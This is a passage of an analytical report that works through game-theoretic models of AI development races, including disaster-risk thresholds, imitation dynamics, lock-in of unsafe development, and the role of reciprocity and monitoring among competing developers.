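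| Speed when unsafe, s | Short-race threshold, 1 − 1/s | Exact threshold in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.010 | 0.029 |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.338 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.664 |

The shortcut works well except when the unsafe developers are only slightly faster. At s = 1.01, they gain 1% from arriving sooner and about another 2% from not paying for safety, so the shortcut leaves out most of their gain by ignoring the cost of safety. The exact threshold is almost three times the shortcut's value, but still only about 3%.

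The size of the prize does not affect the short-race threshold. A bigger prize makes it more attractive to beat a safe rival, but two unsafe developers tie, just as two safe developers do, so each gets half the prize either way. As a pair, they gain only time by skipping safety. At a disaster risk of 0.1, this explains why one unsafe developer could earn 92.7 by being 1% faster, while two could earn only 47.25 each.

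In the running example with s = 1.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the disaster risk is between 0.338 and 0.665. Above 0.665, it becomes a stag hunt, because a developer with a safe rival then does better by being safe too. A developer with an unsafe rival still does better by being unsafe unless the risk is above 0.99, since being safe against that rival earns almost nothing. The outcome that a population of imitators reaches depends instead on the selection threshold.

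### More racers, and disasters that spread

Han and colleagues find the same short-race threshold for any number of developers. With N developers, each gets B/NW per round if all are safe and (1 − p_r) × sB/NW if all are unsafe, so N and the prize B cancel when the two payoffs are compared. The exact threshold rises slightly with N, because each additional developer gives up some payoff to be safe. With five developers and s = 1.5, for example, it is 0.357 instead of 0.338.

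This result depends on the main model's assumption that when an unsafe developer has a disaster, it destroys only that developer's earnings. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also makes the risk private to the developer who takes it. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), models of AI races typically differ in this way from models of climate change, in which everyone bears the same collective risk.

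Han and colleagues tested a version in which a safe developer loses part or all of its earnings when its unsafe rival has a disaster. This changes very little in a short race, because a safe developer that is behind earns little anyway. If the disaster takes everything from both, the safe developer's payoff in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.24, but being unsafe was already far better. The collective threshold stays the same because it compares two safe developers with two unsafe ones, not a mixed pair. The abstract of the published article describes the results as robust to collective setbacks.

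But under this test, two unsafe developers have the same chance of avoiding a disaster as one. If each could cause a disaster independently, and either disaster would ruin both of them, their chance of avoiding one would be (1 − p_r)². With a disaster risk of 0.2 each, they would keep their earnings 64% of the time instead of 80%. All-safe would be better in a short race if 1 > s × (1 − p_r)², so for s = 1.5, it would be better when each developer's disaster risk is above about 0.18, instead of 0.33.

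The threshold rises if disasters are independent and the survivors can divide whatever the others lose, because the prize is then lost only if every developer fails. With two developers, the probability of this is p_r², and the condition becomes 1 > s × (1 − p_r²). The table gives the short-race thresholds for s = 1.5. The last two rows are this report's own calculations.

| What a disaster does | Two developers | Five developers |
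|---|---|---|
| Destroys one developer's share of the prize | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Passes that share to the survivors | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Ruins every developer in the race | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The number of racers therefore matters except under the assumption in the top row. If one careless developer can ruin the rest, adding more careless developers makes the race more dangerous, and safety is better for the group even at a much lower disaster risk.

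However, the risk of a shared catastrophe does not necessarily make anyone slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals who choose when to deploy a dangerous technology and who all suffer the same loss in a catastrophe. Because the loss is the same for everyone, it cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy. A larger catastrophe therefore leaves them all worse off without delaying deployment. In the model of Han and colleagues, by contrast, a developer that stays safe avoids the main loss, so a high enough disaster risk does deter unsafe development.

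### Is unsafe development better below the threshold?

Han and colleagues claim that when disaster risk is below the collective threshold, unsafe development is better for the group. They call this range the innovation zone and warn that forcing developers to be safe there would lower social welfare. With s = 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.2, two unsafe developers earn 0.8 × 77 = 61.6 each, compared with 51 each if both are safe. Han (2023) repeats the warning in *Evolutionary game theory* and reports that sanctions on every risk-taker stifled beneficial innovation in simulations where the gain from speed outweighed the risk.

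The claim is correct about the payoffs in the model. Applying it to a real race requires assuming that a prize won in two thirds of the time is worth one and a half times as much, that developers can start afresh after a disaster, and that only the developers' own gains and losses count. The rest of this section tests these assumptions with calculations made for this report. Except where noted, they keep the original rule that an unsafe developer loses its own share of the prize.

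Speed counts in favour of unsafe development because payoffs are averaged per round. At s = 3, the collective threshold is a disaster risk of about two thirds, so by this measure unsafe development is better even if it has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. Unsafe developers can run three races in the time safe developers need for one, and if half of those succeed, they win one and a half times as much. Averaging this way makes sense if another race with an equally large prize always follows, but much less sense if the prize is a breakthrough that can happen only once.

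Suppose we add up each developer's earnings from a single race without dividing by the number of rounds. With s = 1.5, two safe developers each get 5,000 from the prize and 100 from 100 rounds of income, for a total of 5,100. Two unsafe developers each get 5,000 from the prize and about 133 from 67 rounds of income, or 5,133 if there is no disaster. All-safe is now better at any disaster risk above 1 − 5,100/5,133, which is less than 0.01. If we counted only the prize, the threshold would be exactly zero, because half the prize is the same amount whenever it arrives. At s = 3, two safe developers earn more even without disasters, because the unsafe race ends so soon that its developers collect less income.

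Most people would value getting the prize sooner, but not as much as if it grew by half. Suppose that a safe race takes ten years and that money a year from now is worth about 5% less than money today. With s = 1.5, unsafe developers would get the prize three years and four months earlier. Leaving out the round income, the threshold would be 1 − 1.05^(−3.33), or about 0.15. If the safe race took only two years, the threshold would be about 0.03, because unsafe developers would save only eight months. The length of the race in years doesn't affect the formula 1 − 1/s, but it matters a lot with this more usual kind of discounting. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats discounting as a separate part of the case for racing, alongside the contest itself and the hazard each firm creates for others.

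Even with a long series of races ahead, the average per round is a good measure only if a disaster makes a developer lose only one race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Suppose that a disaster similarly shuts a developer out of all future races but lets it keep the prizes it has already won. In 200 rounds, a developer could run two safe races or three unsafe ones at s = 1.5. If q is the chance of getting through one unsafe race, it could expect q + q² + q³ successful unsafe races, which is more than two only if q is above about 0.81. Skipping safety is therefore worthwhile only if the disaster risk per race is below about 0.19, compared with 0.33 when a disaster loses only one race. With time for 20 safe races or 30 unsafe ones, this threshold falls to about 0.03, because a developer has more future races to lose.

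Then there is the question of whose losses count. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the average payoff in the population of developers. Their figures do not include customers, or anybody else whom a disaster might harm. Suppose that a disaster ruins both developers and also costs outsiders h times the prize. If we go back to averaging per round and count the value of an all-safe race as 1, an all-unsafe race is worth s × (1 − p_r) to the developers and costs outsiders s × p_r × h. All-safe is better overall if

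1 > s × (1 − p_r − p_r × h),

which gives a collective threshold of (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h). If h is 9 and s is 1.5, this is 0.333/10, or about 0.033. So unsafe development with a disaster risk of 0.2 would be well inside the innovation zone if we counted only the developers, but would be a bad bargain if we counted everyone. If each developer could cause a separate disaster that did this much harm to outsiders, the expected harm would double and the threshold would be about 0.018.

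Outsiders may also gain from the technology, so counting only their losses would be one-sided. A new medicine, for example, is worth more to patients than to the company that sells it. If success brings outsiders g times the prize, the threshold becomes (1 − 1/s) × (1 + g)/(1 + g + h). With g and h both equal to 9, it is about 0.18, which is much higher than 0.033 but only about half the original one third. It returns to one third only if a disaster does outsiders no harm beyond the loss of those benefits.

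In all of these cases, the developers' choices stay the same unless they have to bear some of the outside harm. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that firms can agree on a slower pace more easily if they take any social losses into account. Han writes that the right rules for a short race depend on balancing the speed of innovation against the risk of harm to others. The formula 1 − 1/s includes the speed but treats the harm to others as zero.

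## Why does unsafe development spread when everyone would be better off safe?

Unsafe development spreads because developers copy those who earn more than they do, and in a short race the higher earner is usually unsafe. Developers don't get to compare their current earnings with what they would earn if everyone were safe. The table below uses the running example with s = 1.5, a disaster risk of 0.6, and 100 developers, each equally likely to race against any of the others. The payoffs are averages per round, calculated for this report from the payoff table in the previous section.

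| Unsafe developers out of 100 | A safe developer earns | An unsafe developer earns | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| 50 | 25.5 | 46.0 | 35.8 |
| 99 | 0.6 | 31.1 | 30.8 |

In every row, an unsafe developer earns more than a safe one, so a safe developer that compares their earnings has a reason to switch. But each switch lowers the other developers' earnings, and the average falls from about 51 to about 31. The first developer to skip safety earned 61, but its earnings halve as others copy it. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) uses the term frequency-dependent selection for situations in which a strategy's success depends on how common the other strategies are.

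### How copying works

In the model of Han and colleagues, one player at a time gets a chance to change its strategy. It compares its average payoff with that of another player and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × d)),

where d is how much more the other player earns, and β, the selection strength, determines how much the difference matters. This is the Fermi rule, which has its name from a formula in statistical physics. Han and colleagues take it from *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, where β plays the part of an inverse temperature: the hotter the system, the more random the copying.

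If both players earn the same, the chance of copying is 50%. If β is zero, it is 50% whatever they earn. If β is very large, a player always copies someone who earns more and never someone who earns less, however small the difference. Han and colleagues mostly set β to 0.1, so players sometimes copy someone who earns less. In the first row of the table, the unsafe developer is ahead by about 10.5, and a safe developer that compares itself with the unsafe one copies it 74% of the time. In the second row, the gap is about 20.5 and the chance is 89%.

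Evolutionary models began in biology, where successful types have more offspring, but the same mathematics also describes imitation among players with minimal reasoning ability (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008, *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*).

Copying alone could never bring back a strategy that had died out. Han and colleagues therefore let a player occasionally try a strategy that nobody else is using, but they make this so rare that the newcomer's strategy has either spread to everyone or disappeared before the next newcomer comes along. So the whole population nearly always plays the same way. To predict its behaviour in the long run, we need only the takeover probability, which is the chance that the strategy of a single newcomer spreads to all 100 players. (Biologists call it the fixation probability.)

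When strategies don't affect payoffs, the takeover probability is 1 in 100. With random copying, everyone's strategy eventually traces back to the same original player, and each of the 100 is equally likely to be that player.

Even a slight advantage changes this a lot. Suppose that one strategy always earns 0.5 more than another, whatever the mix of players. With β = 0.1, a player who compares the two will choose the better one 51.2% of the time, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. The number of players using the better strategy is then e^0.05, or about 1.05, times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one. There are 99 mixed populations between a single newcomer and a complete takeover, and this factor applies in each of them. As Traulsen and Hauert show, we can multiply the factors to compare takeovers in the two directions:

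e^(0.05 × 99) = e^4.95, or about 141.

Under the formula for a constant advantage, a newcomer with the better strategy takes over 4.9% of the time, about 141 times as often as a newcomer with the worse one (0.035%). Although newcomers with the better strategy usually fail, the population will spend more than 99% of its time playing that strategy if both kinds of newcomer are equally common, because the worse strategy so rarely displaces it.

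The payoff gaps in a short race are far larger than 0.5. At a disaster risk of 0.6, an unsafe newcomer has a 65% chance of taking over a safe population in the running example, and the reverse practically never happens. (These chances are worked out here with the same method.)

### The selection threshold

In a race, the payoff gap between the two strategies changes as one of them spreads. The first player to use a new strategy meets only players of the other kind. Once half the population uses it, its users meet both kinds equally often, and near the end they meet almost only their own kind. How the two takeover probabilities compare depends on the sum of the gaps across all these mixes. Each mix with few users of the new strategy has a mirror image with many, so the sum comes out as if the opponent were equally likely to play either strategy.

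That is the test for risk dominance. Traulsen and Hauert show that, in a large population following the Fermi rule, the risk-dominant strategy has the higher takeover probability at any selection strength.

To apply the test to a short race, we can again ignore the round income and the cost of safety. We measure payoffs in units of B/2W, the amount each of two safe developers gets per round from the prize. Let q = (1 − p_r) × s, the chance of avoiding a disaster multiplied by the speed.

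| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 2q | q |

The 2 is there because an unsafe developer with a safe rival doesn't have to share the prize. Against an opponent equally likely to play either way, being safe earns 1/2 on average and being unsafe earns 3q/2. Safe play is risk dominant if 1 > 3q, which means

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

This is the selection threshold. The collective threshold, 1 − 1/s, is the point where q = 1. The two formulas differ only by the factor of 3, which is the sum of the 2 for beating a safe rival and the 1 for tying with an unsafe one.

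For s = 1.5, the selection threshold is 0.78. With the round income and the cost of safety included, it is 0.775 in the running example.

### Three zones

Han and colleagues use the two thresholds to divide short races into three zones.

| Zone | Disaster risk | With s = 1.5 | Better for the developers as a group | Favoured by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | below 1 − 1/s | below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
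| Dilemma | between the two | 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Compliance | above 1 − 1/(3s) | above 0.78 | Safe | Safe |

Their numerical results agree with this division. With s = 1.5, always-unsafe players dominate the population at a disaster risk of 0.6, and safe or conditionally safe players dominate at 0.9. The boundaries stay the same if the model leaves out conditionally safe players, or if a disaster takes some or all of the safe rival's earnings.

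The width of the dilemma zone is 2/(3s), so the zone is widest when the speed advantage is smallest. At s = 3, it runs from a disaster risk of 0.67 to 0.89. At s = 1.01, it runs from 0.01 to 0.67 and covers about two thirds of all possible risks.

A developer with even the smallest lead wins the whole prize, while the group gains only the time saved, which shrinks to almost nothing as s approaches 1.

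At the upper edge of the dilemma zone, q is one third, so at any speed a population of unsafe developers earns only a third of what it would earn if everyone were safe. In the running example, with s = 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.77, unsafe developers earn 17.7 per round, compared with 51 for safe ones, yet imitation still favours being unsafe.

### Lock-in

The zones predict where a population will spend most of its time in the long run, but they give little information about how it gets there. A population can be stuck in the worse state for a very long time. To find out when this happens, we did our own calculations from the short-race table above and the exact payoffs of the running example.

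As the previous section showed, the game becomes a stag hunt once safety is the best reply to a safe rival. In a short race, this happens when 2q is less than 1, or equivalently when the disaster risk is above 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.67 for s = 1.5. At lower risks, unsafe players do better whatever the mix of players, while at higher risks the better choice depends on what the others do.

Suppose that a share x of the population is safe. A safe developer gets 1 from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one, so it expects x. An unsafe developer expects 2q × x + q × (1 − x), which simplifies to q(1 + x). Being safe therefore pays better only if

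x > q/(1 − q).

Safe developers tend to spread when their share of all developers is above the required share, because they then earn more than unsafe ones. Below it, they earn less and tend to disappear. With s = 1.5, the required share is 82% at a disaster risk of 0.7 (q = 0.45) and 18% at a disaster risk of 0.9 (q = 0.15). At the selection threshold, the required share is exactly 50%.

Unsafe development can lock in because a developer who becomes safe alone earns less. At a disaster risk of 0.9, developers earn 7.7 each per round when all are unsafe and would earn 51 each if all were safe, but the first to become safe would earn 0.6. About 18 of the 100 developers have to be safe at the same time before any of them earns more by being safe than by being unsafe.

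A population can cross this gap by luck, because players sometimes copy others who earn less. The table gives the takeover probabilities in the running example, with s = 1.5 and β = 0.1.

| Disaster risk | Required share of safe developers | One unsafe newcomer takes over a safe population | One safe newcomer takes over an unsafe population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | No share is enough | 65% | less than 1 in 10^40 |
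| 0.7 | 82% | about 1 in 1,100 | less than 1 in 10^40 |
| 0.9 | 18% | less than 1 in 10^40 | about 1 in 6,600 |

At a risk of 0.9, safe play is overwhelmingly favoured in the long run, because an unsafe newcomer has almost no chance against a safe population. Yet a safe newcomer in an unsafe population succeeds only once in about 6,600 attempts. If one developer a month tried being safe, the first success would take about 550 years on average.

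Risk dominance therefore shows only which takeover is likelier, and both can be very unlikely. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) distinguishes between whether a strategy is likelier to take over than its rival and whether it is likelier to take over than pure chance would predict, which is 1/N in a population of N. When selection is very weak, the one-third rule answers the second question. Traulsen and Hauert explain that in a stag hunt, a newcomer beats pure chance if its strategy needs less than one third of the population to do better than its rival. For safe play, this means that q must be below 1/4, or that the disaster risk must be above 1 − 1/(4s), which is 0.83 when s = 1.5. At disaster risks between 0.78 and 0.83, safe play is therefore risk dominant, but a lone safe developer still does worse than chance.

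In the running example, selection is far from weak, and a safe newcomer does much worse than chance even at a risk of 0.9. Safe behaviour can take over only if players mistakenly copy someone who earns less, so making them better at copying lowers its chances. If β rises from 0.1 to 1, players seldom make that mistake, and the chance that a safe newcomer takes over falls from 1 in 6,600 to about 1 in 10^28.

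Where a population starts can therefore matter more than which zone it is in. In his 2023 overview, Han describes 100 development teams that initially choose at random between being always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe, so about two thirds start out safe. That is far above the 18% required for safety to spread at a disaster risk of 0.9 and below the 82% required at 0.7, so this starting point gives the same answer as the long-run analysis. An industry in which everybody already cuts corners would start at 0%, below both thresholds.

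This weakens the conclusion in Han's 2022 overview that only the dilemma zone requires regulation, because in the other two zones the population already ends up with the behaviour that is better for it. Han and colleagues expect regulation to have no effect in the compliance zone, although they allow that encouragement might help players adopt safe behaviour faster when they are unsure of its importance. Their view is reasonable if most developers are safe to begin with, but if developers are locked into unsafe development, a temporary push could make a permanent difference. At a disaster risk of 0.9, getting 18 developers to be safe at once gives safe play slightly better than even odds of taking over, and getting 27 to be safe gives it about a 97% chance. The push could then stop. At a disaster risk of 0.6, the same push would have no lasting effect, because unsafe developers would earn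 more at every stage.

Lock-in can also protect a safe population. At a disaster risk of 0.7, imitation favours unsafe play in the long run, but a population that is already safe would on average withstand about 1,100 unsafe newcomers before one took over. At a risk of 0.6, the first or second newcomer would probably take over. Both risks are in the dilemma zone, and the formula 1 − 1/(3s) doesn't distinguish between them.

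### What if copying is noisier?

These results assume that newcomers are extremely rare and that selection strength, which is how strongly players respond to payoffs, has a particular value. Fernández Domingos and Han checked both assumptions by fitting an imitation model to the choices people made in a two-player race. They added a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the opponent's previous move. The model matched people's behaviour better when selection strength was 0.01 and players tried a random strategy 5% of the time than in the reference case, where the values were 2 and 2%.

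We can't compare 0.01 directly with the 0.1 that Han and colleagues used, because the payoffs in the experiment were on a different scale. But a selection strength 200 times lower than in the reference case means that payoffs explained much less of what people did. With so much noise, the model population no longer settles on one strategy. Several are present most of the time, and the sharp boundaries between the zones become gradual. Unsafe development is also harder to lock in, because some players keep trying safe strategies at random.

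The broad pattern holds in the less noisy reference case. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that, in a reconstruction of this model, the most common strategy is always unsafe at a disaster risk of 0.1, unsafe at first and then copying its opponent at 0.6, and conditionally safe at 0.9. With s = 1.5, as in the experiment, these three risks fall into the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones. The result at 0.6 is new because Han and colleagues did not include that strategy, which becomes safe if its opponent is safe.

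### Why more racers widen the dilemma zone

With N developers in each race, Han and colleagues find that the selection threshold rises to

1 − 1/(N × H_N × s),

where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N. For two developers, H_N is 1.5, so N × H_N is 3 and the formula is the same as before. For five, H_N is about 2.28, and with s = 1.5 the threshold is 0.94.

The formula comes from the same comparison as for two developers, except that we now add up the payoffs over every possible make-up of the group. A safe developer gets 1/N of the prize if all N are safe, and nothing otherwise. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize if it is the only unsafe one, half if there are two, a third if there are three, and so on down to 1/N, each multiplied by q. These fractions add up to H_N, so safe play is risk dominant if 1/N > q × H_N, which gives the threshold above.

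Adding racers shrinks each safe developer's share of a tie. It also makes it more likely that at least one racer is unsafe, which is the reason Han and colleagues give for the wider zone. If 90% of the population is safe, a safe developer's chance of facing only safe rivals is 90% in a two-player race, 66% in a race of five, and 39% in a race of ten.

In a short race, adding racers widens the dilemma zone only at its upper end, because the collective threshold doesn't depend on the number of racers. With s = 1.5, the zone runs from 0.33 to 0.78 for two developers and from 0.33 to 0.94 for five. As the number of racers increases, the upper end approaches 1 and the compliance zone disappears.

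Lock-in also gets worse. We calculated the last column of this table for this report by comparing what safe and unsafe developers earn when each group is drawn at random from a large population.

| Developers in each race | Selection threshold, s = 1.5 | Required share of safe developers at a disaster risk of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.94 | 87% |
| 10 | 0.98 | No share is enough |

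A disaster risk of 0.9 is high enough for safe development to spread from a small minority when each race has two developers, but with five developers at the same risk, even a safe majority of 80% would shrink.

This assumes that any player can meet and copy any other, and that all are equally fast and equally exposed to disaster. A later section covers networks and unequal players.

### If the runner-up gets something

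The selection threshold also depends on the winner taking everything. Suppose instead that the winner gets a share θ of the prize and the loser gets the rest when it reaches the target. (This test and the next are this report's own calculations, and both leave out the round income and the cost of safety.) In units of B/2W, a safe developer with an unsafe rival now gets 2(1 − θ) instead of nothing, and an unsafe developer with a safe rival gets 2θq instead of 2q. Two developers of the same kind still tie, so their payoffs and the collective threshold don't change.

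Adding up each row as before, safe play is risk dominant if 1 + 2(1 − θ) > q(1 + 2θ), so the selection threshold becomes

1 − (3 − 2θ)/((1 + 2θ)s).

| Winner's share of the prize | Selection threshold, s = 1.5 | Selection threshold, s = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.01 |

When the prize is split equally, the selection threshold falls to the collective threshold and the dilemma zone vanishes. An unsafe developer then gains only by finishing sooner, and the group gains in the same way, so nobody has a reason to take a risk that is bad for the group. The zone shrinks steadily as the runner-up's share rises from nothing to an equal split. At s = 1.5, giving the runner-up a quarter of the prize removes about 40% of the zone. The dilemma can therefore arise even when the runner-up gets part of the prize, as long as the winner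 gets more.

### If the survivor inherits the prize

The previous section considered a variation in which a safe rival can still collect the prize after an unsafe winner has a disaster. In the same units, the payoffs are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 2p_r |
| Unsafe | 2(1 − p_r)s | (1 − p_r²)s |

Everyone is better off if all play safe than if all play unsafe when 1 > (1 − p_r²)s. Safe play is risk dominant when 1 + 2p_r > s(1 − p_r)(3 + p_r). With s = 1.5, the first condition holds when p_r is above about 0.58, and the second when it is above about 0.59. The dilemma zone between these values, where everyone would be better off safe but safe play is not risk dominant, is therefore very narrow.

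Even this narrow range is doubtful, because risk dominance is a poor guide here. Between disaster risks of about 0.54 and 0.67, the developers are playing a game of chicken. The rarer strategy has the advantage, so imitation tends to keep both strategies in the population. Traulsen and Hauert warn that takeover probabilities mean little in such games, since takeover time grows exponentially with population size. The developers in this mixture also earn slightly more on average than they would if everyone were safe, because when one developer hurries and the other is careful, the careful one is a backup in case of disaster.

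The dilemma remains when s = 1.01, because at lower disaster risks a safe developer has little chance of inheriting the prize. The thresholds are disaster risks of about 0.10 and 0.45. Up to a risk of about 0.42, a developer does better by being unsafe, whether its rival is safe or unsafe, so no mixture of safe and unsafe developers is stable.

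## Why does playing many rounds not restrain the fastest player?

Playing many rounds restrains a player only if the others can later take back what it gains by cheating, and in a race they cannot take back the prize. They usually can take back the gains in an ordinary repeated game, such as one played with the first payoff table in this report. In that table, a developer earns R = 3 per round if both are safe, T = 5 if it alone is unsafe, and P = 1 if both are unsafe. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with the current one. It can stand for impatience or for the chance that there will be a next round.

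Against a conditionally safe rival, which starts safe and then copies the developer's previous move, staying safe forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Being unsafe forever is worth T in the first round and P in every later one, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Staying safe is worth more if

δ > (T − R)/(T − P).

With these numbers, the threat of retaliation can keep players safe only if δ, the chance that the game continues after each round, is above 1/2. If δ is 80%, staying safe earns 15 on average and always being unsafe earns 9. If δ is 40%, staying safe earns 5 and always being unsafe earns 5.67, so the threat is too weak.

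A developer could also cheat once and then return to safe behaviour. It would gain 2 in the first round and lose 3 in the second, when its rival retaliates, so it benefits only if δ is below 2/3. Sustaining safe behaviour also requires that the developers not know which round is the last. If they both know, nobody can punish cheating in that round, and by backward induction there is then no reason to be safe in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

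### What retaliation can take away

The race of Han and colleagues fails the condition above even without the prize. In the running example with s = 1.5, a developer earns 1 per round if both are safe, 2.4 if it alone is unsafe, and 2 if both are unsafe. The formula requires a discount factor above 1.4/0.4 = 3.5, which is impossible because a discount factor cannot exceed 1. Fernández Domingos and Han, whose experiment uses the same round payoffs, call this kind of game Deadlock. A rival that retaliates cuts an unsafe developer's income from 2.4 to 2 per round, which is still twice what the developer would earn if both were safe. The rival also cannot use the disaster risk to punish the developer, because that risk depends only on the developer's own behaviour.

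The prize makes retaliation even weaker. Suppose a conditionally safe developer races against one that is always unsafe. In the first round, the unsafe developer takes 1.5 steps and the other takes 1. From the second round on, both take 1.5 steps, so the gap stays at half a step. The unsafe developer finishes after about 67 rounds, when its rival has covered 99.5 of the 100 steps and needs another third of a round. In general, the conditionally safe developer falls s − 1 steps behind in the first round and never catches up, because it can match its rival's speed but cannot exceed it. It is in the same position as the late firm in the first patent model, but without that firm's chance of a lucky win.

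The table shows what retaliation costs the unsafe developer per round at a disaster risk of 0.6, using the published payoffs.

| Rival | Prize | Round income | Expected total after disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 150 | 2.40 | 60.96 |
| Conditionally safe | 150 | 2.01 | 60.80 |

Retaliation therefore reduces the unsafe developer's expected earnings by about 0.25%. It has a larger effect on the developer that retaliates, raising its income from 0.6 to almost 2 per round, but that developer still gets no part of the prize.

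This is why Han and colleagues find that, in short races, the selection threshold is the same for always-safe and conditionally safe players. When the round income and the cost of safety are included, retaliation lowers the threshold in the running example only from 0.775 to 0.769 (calculated here from the same payoffs).

### When reciprocity works

Reciprocity matters more in a long race, where nearly all of a developer's earnings come from its regular income, which a rival can reduce.

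At a disaster risk of 0.6, an always-unsafe developer in a very long race earns 0.4 × 2.4 = 0.96 per round from an always-safe rival and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 from an unsafe one. An always-safe developer earns 1 and 0.6. The test for risk dominance compares the sums, and always being unsafe wins by 1.76 to 1.6. Now replace the always-safe developer with a conditionally safe one. These are the published payoffs for such a race, leaving out the prize and the first round:

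| | Rival is conditionally safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionally safe | 1 | 2 |
| Always unsafe | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The conditionally safe developer wins by 3 to 1.6. An unsafe developer can now exploit it only in the first round, and being conditionally safe becomes the risk-dominant strategy.

We can find how long the race must be by putting the prize back in and solving for W. With s = 1.5, a prize of 10,000 and a disaster risk of 0.6, the published payoffs make conditional safety risk dominant once the race is longer than about 2,860 rounds (calculated here). At that length, the prize is worth about 3.5 per round, slightly less than the round benefit of 4. Always being safe is not risk dominant at this disaster risk, however long the race, because it requires a risk above about 0.64. Over a range of risks, therefore, the willingness to retaliate decides which strategy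 imitation favours.

### Can a long race be too safe?

Han and colleagues report that in long races, safe behaviour can spread even where unsafe behaviour would give the group a higher payoff. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each if they avoid a disaster, so both do better by being safe together only if the disaster risk is above 0.5. Speed does not affect this threshold, since two equally fast developers split the market evenly at any speed. But by the published payoffs, conditional safety is risk dominant at any disaster risk above 0.25.

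When the risk is between 0.25 and 0.5, then, the dilemma is reversed. At a risk of 0.4, for example, developers would earn 1.2 each if all were unsafe and 1 each if all were safe, yet imitation favours conditional safety. Han and colleagues conclude that policy in this range should promote risk-taking, and they repeat in their journal abstract that this is needed in some long races.

The result depends on a questionable entry in the preprint's payoff table, the 2 that a conditionally safe developer earns against an unsafe rival. After the first round, both developers do the same thing, but at a disaster risk of 0.6 the conditionally safe developer earns 2 per round and the always-unsafe one earns 0.8, because the table applies the risk only to the always-unsafe developer. This does not fit the model's stated rule that a developer's risk is proportional to the share of rounds in which it is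 unsafe. A conditionally safe developer with an unsafe rival is unsafe in every round except the first, so it should bear almost the full risk.

If we apply the risk to both, the conditionally safe developer earns (1 − p_r) × 2 against an unsafe rival. Conditional safety is then risk dominant if

1 + (1 − p_r) × 2 > (1 − p_r) × 2 + (1 − p_r) × 2.

The first term on the right cancels the second term on the left, which leaves 1 > (1 − p_r) × 2, or p_r > 0.5. This is the same as the collective threshold, so the reversed dilemma disappears. This correction and its consequences are this report's own calculations. At a disaster risk of 0.6, conditional safety still becomes risk dominant if the race is long enough, but that now takes about 20,000 rounds instead of 2,860.

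Han and colleagues get the same threshold of 0.5 when they assume that an unsafe developer's disaster also ruins its rival. They describe this as shared risk making room for more beneficial innovation. The calculation is the same because the conditionally safe developer loses its earnings with probability p_r in both cases.

The original table is right if only a player who wins or ties can suffer a disaster, as in the experiment of Fernández Domingos and Han. A conditionally safe developer always loses to an always-unsafe one by half a step, so under that rule it would face no risk. The preprint does not state this rule. It makes sense if the danger comes from launching the finished product, but it is harder to defend in a long race, where developers earn nearly all their money from products they sell along the way.

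Adding developers widens the published gap between the collective threshold and the threshold for conditional safety. When several developers race, Han and colleagues' conditionally safe player is safe only if everyone was safe in the previous round. With three developers, each still pays the full cost of safety but gets only a third of the market, so the collective threshold rises to 0.75, while the published threshold for conditional safety stays at 0.25. If the risk also applies to the retaliating developers, the threshold for conditional safety rises to 0.75 and the two coincide again.

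Monitoring can still lead developers in a long race to choose safety when they would earn more by all being unsafe. Suppose an unsafe developer is caught in half of all rounds and loses its income in those rounds. An always-safe rival then earns 1.8 per round instead of 0.6. This makes always being safe risk dominant at any disaster risk, although developers would earn more if all were unsafe at risks below one third. The error in the table does not affect this case, since an always-safe developer has no unsafe rounds. With s = 1.5, there is a range of disaster risks where safety is risk dominant but pays less once the chance of getting caught is above about 18% per round. Han and colleagues' warning about long races therefore still applies to closely monitored ones, if only the developers' own earnings count.

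Close monitoring also makes retaliation a poor response. When half of all unsafe rounds are caught, a developer that copies its unsafe rival earns 1.5 per round, even before accounting for its own risk of disaster. It would earn 1.8 by staying safe.

### The cheapest way to win

So far, an unsafe developer has been unsafe either in every round or whenever its rival was unsafe in the round before. But a developer can win a short race with much less risk, by being unsafe just long enough to get ahead. None of the three strategies that Han and colleagues study works this way.

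Take the running example with s = 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.9, which is well inside the compliance zone. A developer that is unsafe in two rounds covers 3 steps in those rounds and the other 97 in 97 safe rounds. It finishes after 99 rounds, a full round before an always-safe rival. Since it was unsafe in only 2 of 99 rounds, its chance of a disaster is 0.9 × 2/99, or about 1.8%. Its expected earnings per round (worked out here) are

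(1 − 0.018) × (10,000/99 + 1.03) = 100.2.

Staying safe earns 51, and being unsafe throughout earns only 15.2. Of the three, two unsafe rounds are by far the best choice.

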